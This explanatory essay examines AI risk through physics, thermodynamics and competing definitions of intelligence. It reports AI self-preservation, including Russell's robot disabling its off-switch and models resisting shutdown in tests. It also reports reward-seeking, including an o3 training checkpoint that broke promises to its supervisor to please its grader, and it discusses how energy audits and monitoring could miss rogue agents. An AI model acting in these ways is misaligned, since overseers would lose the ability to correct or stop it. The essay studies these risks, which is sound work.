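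Counting the weight of the servers he uses, those GPUs would be about 80 million times as heavy as the sun. The Earth contains enough matter to make fewer than 10^24 of them. Roberts acknowledges that the limit is far off, and he asks whether an AI could do anything with 10^37 GPUs that it couldn't do with 10^36. He thinks physical limits matter to people who imagine AI as an infinitely powerful god, but probably not to people who see it as a technology.

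Money would run out much sooner. When Roberts wrote, a computer able to train the best models cost about $100 million. If each new generation costs ten times as much as the last, the world can afford about five more before one computer costs more than the world produces in a year. Progress beyond that would have to come from cheaper chips, better software or a larger economy.

### Can a system learn more than its data contain?

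Lawrence also makes an argument that doesn't depend on energy. A system can't extract more information from data than the data contain, however clever it is. This is true, and in simple cases statisticians can calculate the limit exactly. Suppose we toss a roughly fair coin 100 times to estimate how often it lands heads. No method that is right on average, even one used by a superintelligence, can have a typical error below 5 percentage points, and a student can match that by counting the heads. With 10,000 tosses, the minimum falls to half a point.

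The argument goes wrong if we read "contain" too narrowly, because data can determine far more than anyone has yet worked out from them. For example, the printed numbers in a Sudoku puzzle determine all the others. For anyone with those numbers and unlimited time to think, the finished grid has zero entropy, so it adds no information in Shannon's sense. People with limited time still learn something by solving the puzzle.

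Mathematics is an extreme case, because every theorem follows from the axioms. Genewein and colleagues list an AI proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations among recent results. The proof was new, so no model could have copied it from its training data, but it follows from definitions and axioms that have been in textbooks for generations. People had the data they needed for such proofs but lacked the ability to find them. The AI proofs of 2026 are therefore consistent with Lawrence's limit, and they also show how little the limit restricts.

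The same goes for the claim that self-improvement violates the conservation of information. An AI that discovers a faster way to multiply matrices, and then uses it, has improved itself without learning anything new about the world, because the faster method follows from arithmetic.

For questions about the world, the limit is more serious. Thinking alone can't reveal how a new drug affects the liver if the existing data don't determine it, so someone has to run an experiment, which takes time. This is a good reason to expect an intelligence explosion to go more slowly in medicine than in mathematics, but a weaker reason to expect AI to stop at the human level, because people face the same limit and machines can run experiments too. For example, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by trying things.

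Present models also seem far from the limit. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of about 10 billion tokens in a lifetime, and that GPT-4 may have trained on 1,000 times as much. If people can learn what they do from so little data, a better learner could probably get much more out of the data models already have. The comparison is inexact because people also inherit a good deal from evolution and learn by touching and moving things.

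### Does nature favour whatever dissipates the most?

Effective accelerationism began online in 2022. Its founders, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, drew on England's work on dissipative adaptation. They argued that thermodynamics favours civilisations that capture and use more free energy, and that people should help this process along. Zhu and Zhu similarly write that open systems "naturally evolve to maximize the flow and dissipation of energy", describe the growth of intelligence as a physical imperative, and conclude that nobody should halt it.

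1. Nature favours systems that dissipate more energy.
2. Advanced AI would dissipate more energy, so its arrival is inevitable.
3. What is inevitable in this way is also good, or at least wrong to resist.

The first step is a loose version of the maximum entropy production principle, according to which a system away from equilibrium settles into whichever of its possible states produces entropy fastest. This is a much stronger claim than the second law, which rules out a fall in total entropy but doesn't set how fast it rises. A pan of water on a stove seems to support the principle. At low heat, the heat spreads through still water, but once the heat is high enough, the water starts to circulate, which carries the heat upwards faster.

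Electric current appears to do the opposite. Suppose 3 amps flow into a junction and can leave through two wires, with resistances of 1 ohm and 2 ohms. The heat produced in each wire per second is its current squared times its resistance.

| Current through the 1-ohm wire | Current through the 2-ohm wire | Total heat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 amps | 0 | 9 watts |
| 2 amps | 1 amp | 6 watts |
| 1.5 amps | 1.5 amps | 6.75 watts |
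| 0 | 3 amps | 18 watts |

The real current splits 2 to 1, which produces the *least* heat of any split. If both wires are at the same fixed temperature, it also produces entropy most slowly. Defenders of the principle reply that we can instead fix the battery's voltage, rather than the total current, and require the heat to equal the power the battery supplies. The same split then produces the *most* heat of any allowed split. Both calculations are correct, so the principle predicts nothing until someone chooses what to hold fixed. We can make that choice for two wires, but nobody knows what to hold fixed for a civilisation.

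Lawrence's work gives another reason to doubt the accelerationists' version. His model follows a maximum entropy production rule, but in the March talk he acknowledges that the principle is controversial and lists conditions under which it emerges. One is that nothing drives the system from outside. Life on Earth and data centres don't meet this condition, because sunlight drives life and power stations drive data centres. England's work doesn't justify applying the principle to them either, because his exact result doesn't show that a system will take the path that releases the most heat.

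### From a tendency to a duty

Even if nature did favour faster dissipation, this would not single out intelligence. A one-megaton nuclear bomb releases as much energy in an instant as a 7-megawatt data centre uses in 19 years. Zhu and Zhu call war "the ultimate entropy generator", and they mean it as a criticism. An accelerationist could answer that a civilisation spreading through the galaxy would dissipate more in the long run than any war. But a rule that favours the fastest dissipation now does not favour dissipating less now to reach a larger total later. Someone would have to choose that larger total as a goal and plan for it, and they could choose a different goal.

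A tendency is also far from a certainty. Coal seams have kept their free energy for some 300 million years, despite the oxygen in the air above them. People can also choose to use less energy. Britain uses about a quarter less than it did in 2000, even though its economy has grown. This shows that a country can go against the trend for decades without breaking any law of physics. It doesn't show that the trend is easy to reverse, because part of the fall came from factories moving abroad and the world as a whole uses more energy.

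Zhu and Zhu rely on this freedom to choose. After describing growth as an imperative, they describe four possible futures: one without AI, one in which AI saves energy and people keep the savings, one in which people use the savings for more AI while total heat stays level, and an accelerationist one that pushes heat as close as possible to what the planet can bear. They prefer the third and consider the accelerationist future dangerously fragile, because an unexpected shock could push it past the limit. This worry is sensible but hard to reconcile with their starting point, since a universe that really favoured maximum dissipation would favour the future they warn against. One of their main arguments for AI is that it could reduce total heat, for instance by planning more fuel-efficient routes for the world's 40,000 large ships.

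The last step, from inevitable to good, fails even if the earlier steps hold. Every building eventually falls down, partly because of the second law, but nobody thinks it wrong to mend a roof. Ageing is natural too, and doctors treat its effects. A movement to bring about superintelligence also makes sense only if people can affect whether, when or in what form it arrives, and then they need a reason to want it that doesn't come from thermodynamics.

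Claims that superintelligence is inevitable can do harm even when they don't rely on physics. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, who writes that once people accept AGI as inevitable, "we stop asking whether it should be built". He also finds it suspicious that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. Their motives don't make the forecast false, but he is right that a forecast about what people will do is different from a law of nature.

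The more serious argument for inevitability is competition. If one company or country holds back, another may build the system first, so nobody wants to stop. This pressure can be powerful, but it comes from what rivals expect of each other, and governments have sometimes eased such pressure by making agreements and checking that the other side keeps them.

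## Does danger require a machine that maintains itself?

Rivalry may push people to build powerful AI, but some scientists doubt, on biological grounds, that the AI itself would ever be anyone's rival.

1. The drives to survive and to dominate evolved in organisms, which must maintain themselves or die.
2. AI systems did not evolve and do not maintain themselves.
3. So AI systems have no drive to survive or dominate.
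4. A system without these drives will not try to take control from people.
5. So AI poses no risk of takeover, though people may still misuse it.

Today's models certainly don't maintain themselves, which is also why they have so little semantic information. The dispute is over what follows from this.

### Horns, cells and domestic animals

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the argument in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal survive but don't make it want to dominate. They cite female Asian elephants, which are among the most intelligent animals yet live in close groups without clear hierarchies. They conclude that because AI never went through natural selection, its intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it". They expect people to use AI as a weapon but to stay in command of it.

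Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, goes further and denies that algorithms are agents at all, because their goals come from a programmer or user. An organism builds its own parts, and its first goal, which nobody gave it, is to keep doing so. Jaeger adds that general intelligence includes setting one's own goals and coping with ill-defined problems, and he doesn't expect an algorithm to do either. GPT-6 Astra's success at games with no stated rules or aim is hard to reconcile with his view on ill-defined problems.

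Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, ties consciousness to the way a living body regulates itself. If he is right, a machine without a metabolism probably can't fear death. But Seth treats intelligence and consciousness as separate, so his account doesn't imply that an unconscious machine would be harmless. Herzog and Herzog (2025), in *Superintelligence*, suggest that intelligence alone can be a useful tool but becomes hazardous when it is part of a self-producing system. But they accept that an AI without consciousness might also resist human control.

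The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich give a Darwinian version in *The Selfish Machine*. Dan Hendrycks had argued in 2023 that competition would select for selfish AI, much as evolution selected for selfish animals. Boudry and Friederich reply that developers choose which systems to keep, so AI is more like a domestic animal than a wild one. Breeders made dogs tamer than wolves by selecting for tameness. They say AI would become dangerous in a Darwinian way if it went feral and reproduced without human supervision. Boudry restated the reassuring argument in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026).

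Biologists disagree about whether the agency of living things is special. Those who believe it is special often hold that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain it. DiFrisco and Gawne (2024), in *Biological agency*, call that claim theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology.

Things can be deadly even without the special kind of agency that organisms may have. Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, hold that only cells have minimal agency and that viruses merely appear to have it. A virus has no metabolism and uses the energy and machinery of the cells it infects. Yet the smallpox virus killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. This doesn't refute LeCun and Zador, because smallpox evolved, but it shows that something can spread and kill without maintaining itself.

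Soto and Sonnenschein attribute any harm from AI to the people who design and use it. They may be right about who is to blame, but that doesn't tell us whether those people could stop the harm. For example, a landmine left over from a war can still injure a farmer who steps on it, even though it no longer serves anyone's purpose.

### Staying on as a means to an end

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself whatever its goal, unless its designers took special care to prevent this. His example was a robot built only to play chess well. It can't play if someone switches it off, and it can play better with more computers, so it has a reason to resist being switched off and to acquire more of them. Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the general claim that agents with very different goals would seek some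 of the same means. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts the argument more briefly by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for delivering coffee and nothing for anything else, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it can disable the switch without losing points, doing so raises its expected score from 0.9 to 1. The best plan therefore includes disabling the switch, even though the robot doesn't fear death or want power. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton making the same argument, that an agent able to form subgoals will realise "it needs to survive in order to achieve the goals we gave it".

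Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in 2021. Suppose switching an agent off leads to one final outcome, while staying on lets it choose among three others. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, the best one has a three in four chance of requiring the agent to stay on. With 99 outcomes open to a running agent, the chance is 99 in 100. The result resembles the idea behind empowerment, that having options is useful for many purposes.

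An AI can lack an evolved survival instinct and still have a reason to survive, if it has goals and plans well enough to work out that achieving them requires it to survive. Such an AI could be dangerous even if it doesn't maintain itself.

### Would a real system reason this way?

In an online debate after the 2019 article, LeCun replied to Russell that nobody clever enough to build such a machine would be foolish enough to give it a goal without safeguards. In the coffee example, a designer could subtract 0.2 points for disabling the switch. The robot would then expect 0.8 points for disabling the switch and 0.9 for leaving it alone, so it would choose the latter. Such a penalty works for any action the designer thinks of, but a more capable robot might find another way to avoid being switched off, such as locking the door behind it or waiting until nobody is nearby.

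Russell and his colleagues proposed a different safeguard in their paper "The Off-Switch Game". Suppose a robot has a plan that is equally likely to gain its user 10 points or lose the user 8.

| What the robot does | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets the user decide | 10 | 0 | 5 |

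Having a goal doesn't inevitably lead a machine to protect itself. For example, a robot whose goal is to satisfy the user's preferences, but which is uncertain what they are, does best by leaving the user in control. This incentive disappears if the robot becomes certain, and it can reverse if the user often makes mistakes. Nobody has shown how to train a large model to have this kind of uncertainty reliably.

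Survival also isn't always useful. A robot has little reason to stay switched on if a colleague can fetch the coffee equally well. The same is mostly true of a language model that runs in thousands of copies, though it might still resist an update that changed the goal of every copy. An agent with a five-minute task has little to gain from a long struggle for power. Resisting may also fail and bring on the shutdown it was meant to prevent. These objections are weaker for an agent that manages a company for years.

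The more basic doubt is whether trained models have stable goals. Turner's result concerns agents that perfectly pursue goals drawn at random, and developers don't produce models that way. A model may be more like a large collection of habits, honest in one setting and deceptive in another, than like Russell's robot, which maximises a single number. If so, it might never connect being switched off today with failing at something next month. Such a model could still have harmful habits, but it would be much less likely to carry out a long plan against its developers. Experiments are needed to find out whether models are like this.

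### What training instils

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers can't tell from high scores alone whether the model has learned to do what they intended or to score well with the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run.

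1. They had a language model write thousands of false documents, such as news articles and memos. These described a world in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. They trained one copy of o3 on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that tempted the model to break an explicit promise to its supervisor.

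The documents covered only what each party liked, not how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate a model they had read about.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

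The later version's behavior depended far more on what it believed about its grader, even when this put it at odds with its developer. On average, the same trend appeared across 14 coding tests involving harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it correctly identified that party.

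The versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The effect also may not generalize to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Still, the o3 result is direct evidence against the assumption that a machine's intelligence will serve whatever goals we set, since OpenAI's leadership did not ask for a model that put its grader first. It is weaker evidence that models try to preserve themselves, because Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding retraining. Either motive could lead a model into conflict with people even though it has no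 metabolism. A model that sought high scores, for instance, could get them by taking control of the scoring. Researchers have also found that some models resist being shut down in tests.

*Physics of RL* offers a simple mathematical model of why training would produce a reward-seeker. For each kind of task, an AI can learn a local skill that works there, or it can learn to reason about what the grader will reward, which may help on every kind. Suppose training consists of 100,000 attempts. If they are spread evenly over 10 kinds of task, each local skill gets 10,000 rounds of practice, but with 1,000 kinds, each gets only 100. Reasoning about the grader still gets practice on all of them. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking win out over local skills even if it starts out very rare.

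This is not inevitable, because a system could in principle memorise good actions for every training task and never represent reward at all. In the model, reward-seeking wins only if it earns more reward than the local skills or improves quickly enough to catch up, and if what it learns on one task carries over to others. Working out what the user wants would carry over just as well. Variety in training tasks should therefore favour general strategies over narrow ones, and reward-seeking has an advantage over honest helpfulness mainly where graders make mistakes.

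Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, developed a more general framework in December 2026. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) says the framework is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can deal with the cause of a bad trait. The framework also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. The researchers derived it mathematically and tested it on real models.

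The mathematics of training can closely resemble that of population genetics. In the simplest equation of this kind, a behaviour spreads according to how common it already is and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. If it starts in 1% of attempts and its odds rise by 10% each round, it reaches half of all attempts after about 48 rounds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a related equation to 318 training runs. With one constant fitted to a single run, the predicted gains in reward correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. The equation also predicted how changes in the reward would suppress misbehaviour.

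AI systems go through selection in training, though LeCun and Zador are right that it isn't natural selection. Selection can continue after training, when people decide which systems to keep. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a family of AI copies that survive only if they do what people reward. Suppose people want an agent to continue its task in 80% of cases and stop in the other 20%, with no way to tell in advance which case it is in. A family whose copies always continue will lose all of them the first time people want the agent to stop. The fastest-growing family has 80% of its copies continue and 20% stop. This selection doesn't require any copy to maintain itself.

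This partly supports Boudry and Friederich, because selection by people can favour caution and obedience. But a grader sees only the work a model submits, unlike a dog breeder, who can see whether a puppy bites. Selecting for work that looks good to the grader can produce a model that differs from what its developers wanted, even while people still control the selection.

### Dumb machines that find their own energy

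In *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025), Hossaini, an engineer at King's College London, accepts that danger comes from living agency but does not find this reassuring. He argues that evolution produced agency in bacteria long before it produced brains, so a machine could acquire it without being very intelligent. He fears that "biodigital agents" that seek energy and reproduce could become an invasive species well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

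He takes his definition of an agent from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. An agent must reproduce, capture energy, and complete at least one thermodynamic work cycle, a repeating process that turns energy into work as an engine does. Kauffman was less certain of this definition, writing on Edge that he was "not sure" of his answer.

Hossaini gives good evidence that simple machines can do complex things. He cites a crude robot from 1998 that used a small neural network to learn to avoid obstacles and identify objects, helped by its limited vision and movement. Research on basal cognition supports the same point about organisms. Engineers have also built machines that feed themselves. EcoBot II, a robot from Bristol, got its electricity from microbes that digested dead flies. But none of these machines could build a copy of itself, which is much harder. A bacterium makes its parts from simple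 chemicals, while a robot's chips come from some of the most complicated factories in the world. Soto and Sonnenschein, replying to Hossaini, think it unlikely that machines will acquire agency of this kind.

He proposes engineering standards that stop machines from taking energy directly from their surroundings, audits of the energy that digital systems use, and containment methods borrowed from epidemiology. He would also search the internet for odd patterns of energy and information, much as astronomers search for signals from aliens. These measures have the advantage that inspectors could check them without determining a machine's goals.

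| System | Source of energy | Covered by a ban on harvesting? | Likely to show up in an energy audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar-powered weather buoy | Sunlight | Yes, unless exempt | No, it isn't on the grid |
| Self-copying solar robot (hypothetical) | Sunlight | Yes | No, unless it also uses the grid |
| Hidden computers on stolen mains power | Grid | Unclear | Yes |
| WannaCry, a self-copying program that disrupted British hospitals in 2017 | Its victims' computers | No | Probably not |
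| Agent misusing a company's data centre | The company | No | Probably not |

Energy audits can catch large thefts of electricity, but they would be much worse at catching a dangerous agent in a data centre, because the building is supposed to use a lot of power. An agent running without permission on eight chips might draw 10 kilowatts, about 0.14% of what a 7-megawatt data centre uses. If it did something harmful on chips that its developer had assigned to it, the electricity bill wouldn't change. An agent with money could also rent computers, and its power use would look like any other customer's. Records of who runs which programs, and monitoring of what the agents do, would be far more useful. Hossaini's search for odd patterns of information is closer to this kind of monitoring than his energy audits are.

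A ban on harvesting would leave such an agent dependent on people, which gives them some power over it because they can cut off its electricity. If it killed everyone, it would soon lose its power stations, so it has a reason to keep people alive until machines can replace them, but less reason to leave them in charge. A dictator also depends on other people to grow food and run power stations, and stays in power by controlling them.

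Hossaini's measures might still be worth adopting against the danger he describes. A machine that copied itself outdoors would be very hard to recall, and prevention would take little effort while nobody can build one. But the measures could not replace work on the goals and oversight of more intelligent systems, because an agent can be dangerous even if it depends on people for electricity.

### Would needs make a machine more careful?

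Some researchers want to give machines a version of the self-maintenance that Hossaini fears. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, neuroscientists at the University of Southern California, proposed robots with soft, easily damaged bodies that would sense their own condition and act to keep it within safe limits. This kind of regulation is called homeostasis, and the human body uses it to control its temperature. Man and Damasio thought that a machine that had to protect itself from harm might develop an equivalent of feelings, and that if it also shared the feelings of others, it might treat them well.

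Reinforcement learning can include such needs. In a 2014 model by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin, an agent's reward is the amount by which an action brings its body closer to a target state. Suppose a robot's target is an 80% charge and its battery is at 50%. Charging to 70% cuts the shortfall from 30 points to 10, so the reward is 20. Charging from 70% to 90% earns nothing, because both levels are 10 points from the target.

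A need like this can give a machine a reason to secure resources, even though it can be satisfied and so looks safer than a goal of collecting as much of something as possible. A robot with a full battery has no immediate use for more power, but if it has to stay charged for years and can't be sure of the supply, it has a reason to secure that supply in advance. People similarly store grain and fight over farmland, though they can eat only so much at one meal.

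In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested parts of the proposal with an image classifier whose decisions affected its own ability to learn, so a mistake could damage it. When the correct labels kept changing, it adapted better than an ordinary classifier, and its advantage was greatest when they changed fastest. This suggests that vulnerability can make a system more adaptable, but it doesn't show that the system would take more care of anyone else.

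Naoto Yoshida and Man tested that more directly in 2024, with simulated agents that each had to keep their own internal state healthy. Agents did not help a partner just because they had needs of their own and could see that the partner was in need. They helped only when the researchers linked their internal states, so that a partner's distress also harmed the agent itself.

In a real machine, the link would have to rely on some measurement of how people are doing. A capable agent might find it easier to change the measurement than to help people, for example by stopping them from reporting problems. This is the same reward-seeking problem, with the machine's own wellbeing as the reward.

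Giving a robot needs of its own would probably make it more careful when the same event would harm both it and people. A self-driving car that avoided damage to itself would have a reason to avoid crashes, but less reason to avoid hitting a cyclist, because that would do the car little damage. If we wanted to cut a robot's power or send it into a burning building, its needs would give it a reason to resist. They would also add the kind of survival drive whose absence reassures LeCun and Zador, on top of any instrumental reason the machine already had to stay on. Seth advises against trying to build conscious machines, partly because they might suffer and would have interests of their own. A homeostatic machine need not be conscious, but if it were, switching it off could wrong it, even if doing so protected people.

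## Does the choice of definition change the estimate of risk?

A machine can be dangerous without maintaining itself, so a definition of intelligence as self-maintenance would be a poor guide to danger. Other definitions may be too. One way to find out is to state the argument for risk without the word "intelligence" and see what the argument loses.

### The argument without the word

1. Capability: people will build systems that can bring about many outcomes that people can't.
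2. Goals: those outcomes may differ from the ones the developers intended.
3. Conflict: in bringing them about, the systems will take or damage things that people need.
4. Loss of control: the systems will also be able to keep going when people try to stop or correct them.

The steps about goals and conflict hardly change, because they are not about intelligence. The capability step becomes easier to check, because a tester can find out whether a machine can break into a bank's computers but can't test whether it is "superintelligent" until someone defines the word.

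The step about loss of control is weakened most. In the original version it seemed to follow from the first step, since a system far more intelligent than people would presumably outwit them. It no longer follows, because it relied on an assumption implied by the word "intelligence", that a system good at some things would be good at others. Anyone who wants to use that assumption has to defend it.

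The test favors defining intelligence as success at reaching goals, because "bringing about outcomes" is close to that definition. Someone who thinks intelligence requires understanding might say the test leaves out the main thing, but a system could cause people to lose control of a power grid whether or not it understood anything.

Replacing the word with a grander one shouldn't affect the risk either. In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for the new term. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions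 for objectives set by people, which can include email spam filters. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. A new definition could change which systems the law covers.

### An explosion of what?

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated the argument for an intelligence explosion without the word "intelligence". The usual version concludes that there will be a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers pointed out that this assumes a measure of intelligence that applies to every system. His version needs only two capacities, G and H.

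1. G amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G.
2. People can create a system with more G than they have.
3. H is a capacity we care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H.

If nothing intervenes, G explodes and H follows. Chalmers suggests that G could be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

Suppose each system creates a successor with 10% more G. After 49 generations, G has grown a hundredfold. If a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, it takes 73 generations, so H can lag far behind G without stopping the explosion. Shrinking gains in G, however, can stop it. If the first gain is 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, G never grows by more than about 21% in total.

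Chalmers considered diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He still thought proportionate gains plausible, partly because small differences in design ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing comparable. This is weak evidence, since Turing drew on the work of many others. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions lack support and that Chalmers doesn't overcome the case for scepticism. The history of computer chips gives some reason for doubt. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that improving chips at the usual rate took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But if AI systems can do the research, a company can get 18 times as many researchers by running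 more copies.

Today the obvious candidate for G is skill at AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic's model Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this and several other items on the critic's list ordinary business. Such a figure shows that AI contributes to its own improvement, but not whether each gain leads to another as large.

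So the explosion argument doesn't need a general measure of intelligence. *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) concludes that the dispute over general intelligence is a "red herring". That is true of whether something could explode, but whether the explosion would matter still depends on G correlating with abilities that matter for control. The dispute is relevant here because psychologists' g summarises correlations between abilities. Chalmers calls the strength of such correlations a substantive open question. He adds that G needs to correlate only with the capacity to *create* systems that have H. For example, a program that is hopeless at persuasion might be able to write one that is good at it.

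Even if the correlations are strong, people might decide not to build such systems, or the systems might not build successors. Chalmers thought that a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention was most likely to stop an intelligence explosion.

### If there is no single scale

Crane denies that intelligence has a scale. He told Arnold that what counts as intelligent depends on the context, so someone who reasons badly about mathematics may understand other people very well. Crane concludes that there can be no singularity. But he accepts that we can investigate which cognitive capacities people have, and Chalmers's argument for a singularity relies only on such capacities.

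Others had made related objections. In 2017 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He noted that a squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns. In 2018 Steven Pinker objected to the idea that intelligence can solve any problem, because learning about the world requires experiments, which take time. Chollet argued in 2017 that intelligence is always tied to a situation, and gave the example of a human brain in an octopus's body, which might not survive for long. He also thought that most human ability lies in our civilisation, with its books and tools, and that no single brain could redesign itself into something much more intelligent.

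A defender of the risk argument can reply that a system needs only to surpass people at enough separate abilities. If it beats the best people at every skill that control depends on, it ranks above them however we weight those skills. We need to agree on weights only when the system is better at some skills and people are better at others. Leike and Hutter showed that no agent can be at least as good as every other in all computable environments, but that doesn't rule out a system that beats people at a short list of practical skills.

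The system may not need to outperform people on everything on the list. Gorillas are stronger than people and better at living in a forest, yet their survival depends on what people decide. Chollet could answer that people owe this power to civilisation rather than to their individual brains. That is largely true, but AI systems can use the same books and tools, and people are giving them access to more of the tools.

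The objection is a bigger problem for forecasts. If all abilities rose together, we could follow one curve and predict when it would pass the human level. But Kelly and colleagues' test showed that people and models find different questions hard, so AI may pass the human level at some abilities decades before others. Suppose three abilities are relevant to a takeover, and AI surpasses people at them in 2027, 2029 and 2040. An average of the three might pass the human level in 2031, but the danger would begin in 2027 if any one ability were enough, or in 2040 if a takeover needed all three.

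Yudkowsky's picture of the village idiot and Einstein close together on one line has the same weakness. It suggests that a machine would pass quickly from one to the other, but a real model can be above Einstein at one task and below the village idiot at another. The shape of a curve also depends partly on the choice of scale. An ability that doubles every year rises ever more steeply on a linear scale but follows a straight line on a logarithmic one. Chalmers acknowledged that rescaling a measure could make his original argument fail, and he required a measure that roughly matches our intuitions.

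Some warnings about superintelligence include a numerical comparison of intelligence that they don't need. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, doubts that people could control a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as Giella reports. "1000x smarter" has no clear meaning without a scale for measuring intelligence, but the warning requires only that the system be more capable than humans in every field.

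### Danger as a concentration of cognitive work

The mathematician Daniel Murfet restates the risk in thermodynamic terms in *Cognitive Work and AI Safety*. He defines cognitive work as directed changes in the world's information content that are unlikely to occur by chance. A data centre running AI models is a source of cognitive work, much as a power plant connected to machines is a source of physical work. Cognitive work resembles Yudkowsky's optimization power, but Murfet focuses more on what happens when a lot of it accumulates.

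Murfet starts from a pattern in the history of technology, in which people discover a useful phenomenon, find that using it takes extreme conditions, and then need controls in proportion to those conditions. A nuclear reactor, for example, has a strong vessel because nobody could survive the heat and pressure inside. Murfet argues that people have also evolved to cope with a limited range of cognitive conditions, such as the speed and complexity of the events they have to predict. Large numbers of thinking machines could push conditions outside that range.

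On this account, people could lose control even if no single system had the wrong goal. Many AI systems that each make sensible decisions could together create stable patterns that people can't understand or change, just as water molecules form a whirlpool without any intention to do so. Murfet suggests that the shift might be sudden, like water turning to steam.

Murfet cites studies of automated trading as early evidence. A familiar case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another so fast that the Dow Jones index fell about 9% below its opening level, then recovered most of the loss the same day. The programs could all have been following their owners' instructions. The crash fits Murfet's pattern, although regulators later regained control by introducing rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too quickly.

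A commenter on the essay objected that the concept of work is useful in physics because of the laws of thermodynamics, and asked what laws play the same role for cognitive work. An engineer can account for every joule in a power plant because energy is conserved. Cognitive work seems harder to account for, since people can copy algorithms and a short password can unlock a powerful system. The commenter also imagined a model trained to match labels from a secure random-number generator. This model would have undergone as much optimization as a language model but would be useless.

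Murfet answered that the laws "are just information theory". He compared the useless model to a power plant built out of dark matter, which may hold plenty of energy but has no connection to anything we want to move. A model does cognitive work for someone only if a chain of related variables links that person's question to what the model has learned. If a student thinks four answers to a chemistry question are equally likely and the model rules out two, the student's uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1.

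Information theory has a law for such chains. If a message passes from A to B to C, C can't carry more information about A than B does. But this law only sets a maximum, unlike the conservation of energy. Lifting a second, equally heavy boulder up a hill takes as much work as lifting the first. But training a large model may take 10^13 joules, while copying the finished file takes perhaps 10^4, and the copy can do everything the original can.

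Murfet insists that cognitive work "is literally work". Landauer's limit ties some changes in information to energy, but the limit is the same whatever the information is about. To judge danger, we would still have to say which changes matter. Murfet concedes that the idea can become an empty slogan if people use it carelessly, and that he doesn't yet have a mathematical model. His account is most useful as a reminder to look at many systems together, because testing each one separately could miss the risk.

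### What each definition leads us to look for

| Definition of intelligence | Directs attention to | Evidence that would raise concern | Evidence that would lower it | Overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured mental ability | Strengths and gaps compared with people | Models close their last gaps, such as memory | Important gaps persist | Goals, and ability beyond the top of the scale |
| Computational power | Chips and training runs | Computing power grows faster | Chip supply stalls | Better algorithms, and what the computation is for |
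| Success at reaching goals | What a system can bring about, and what it aims at | It completes long tasks despite resistance | It fails when people try to stop it | Harm that no system aims at |
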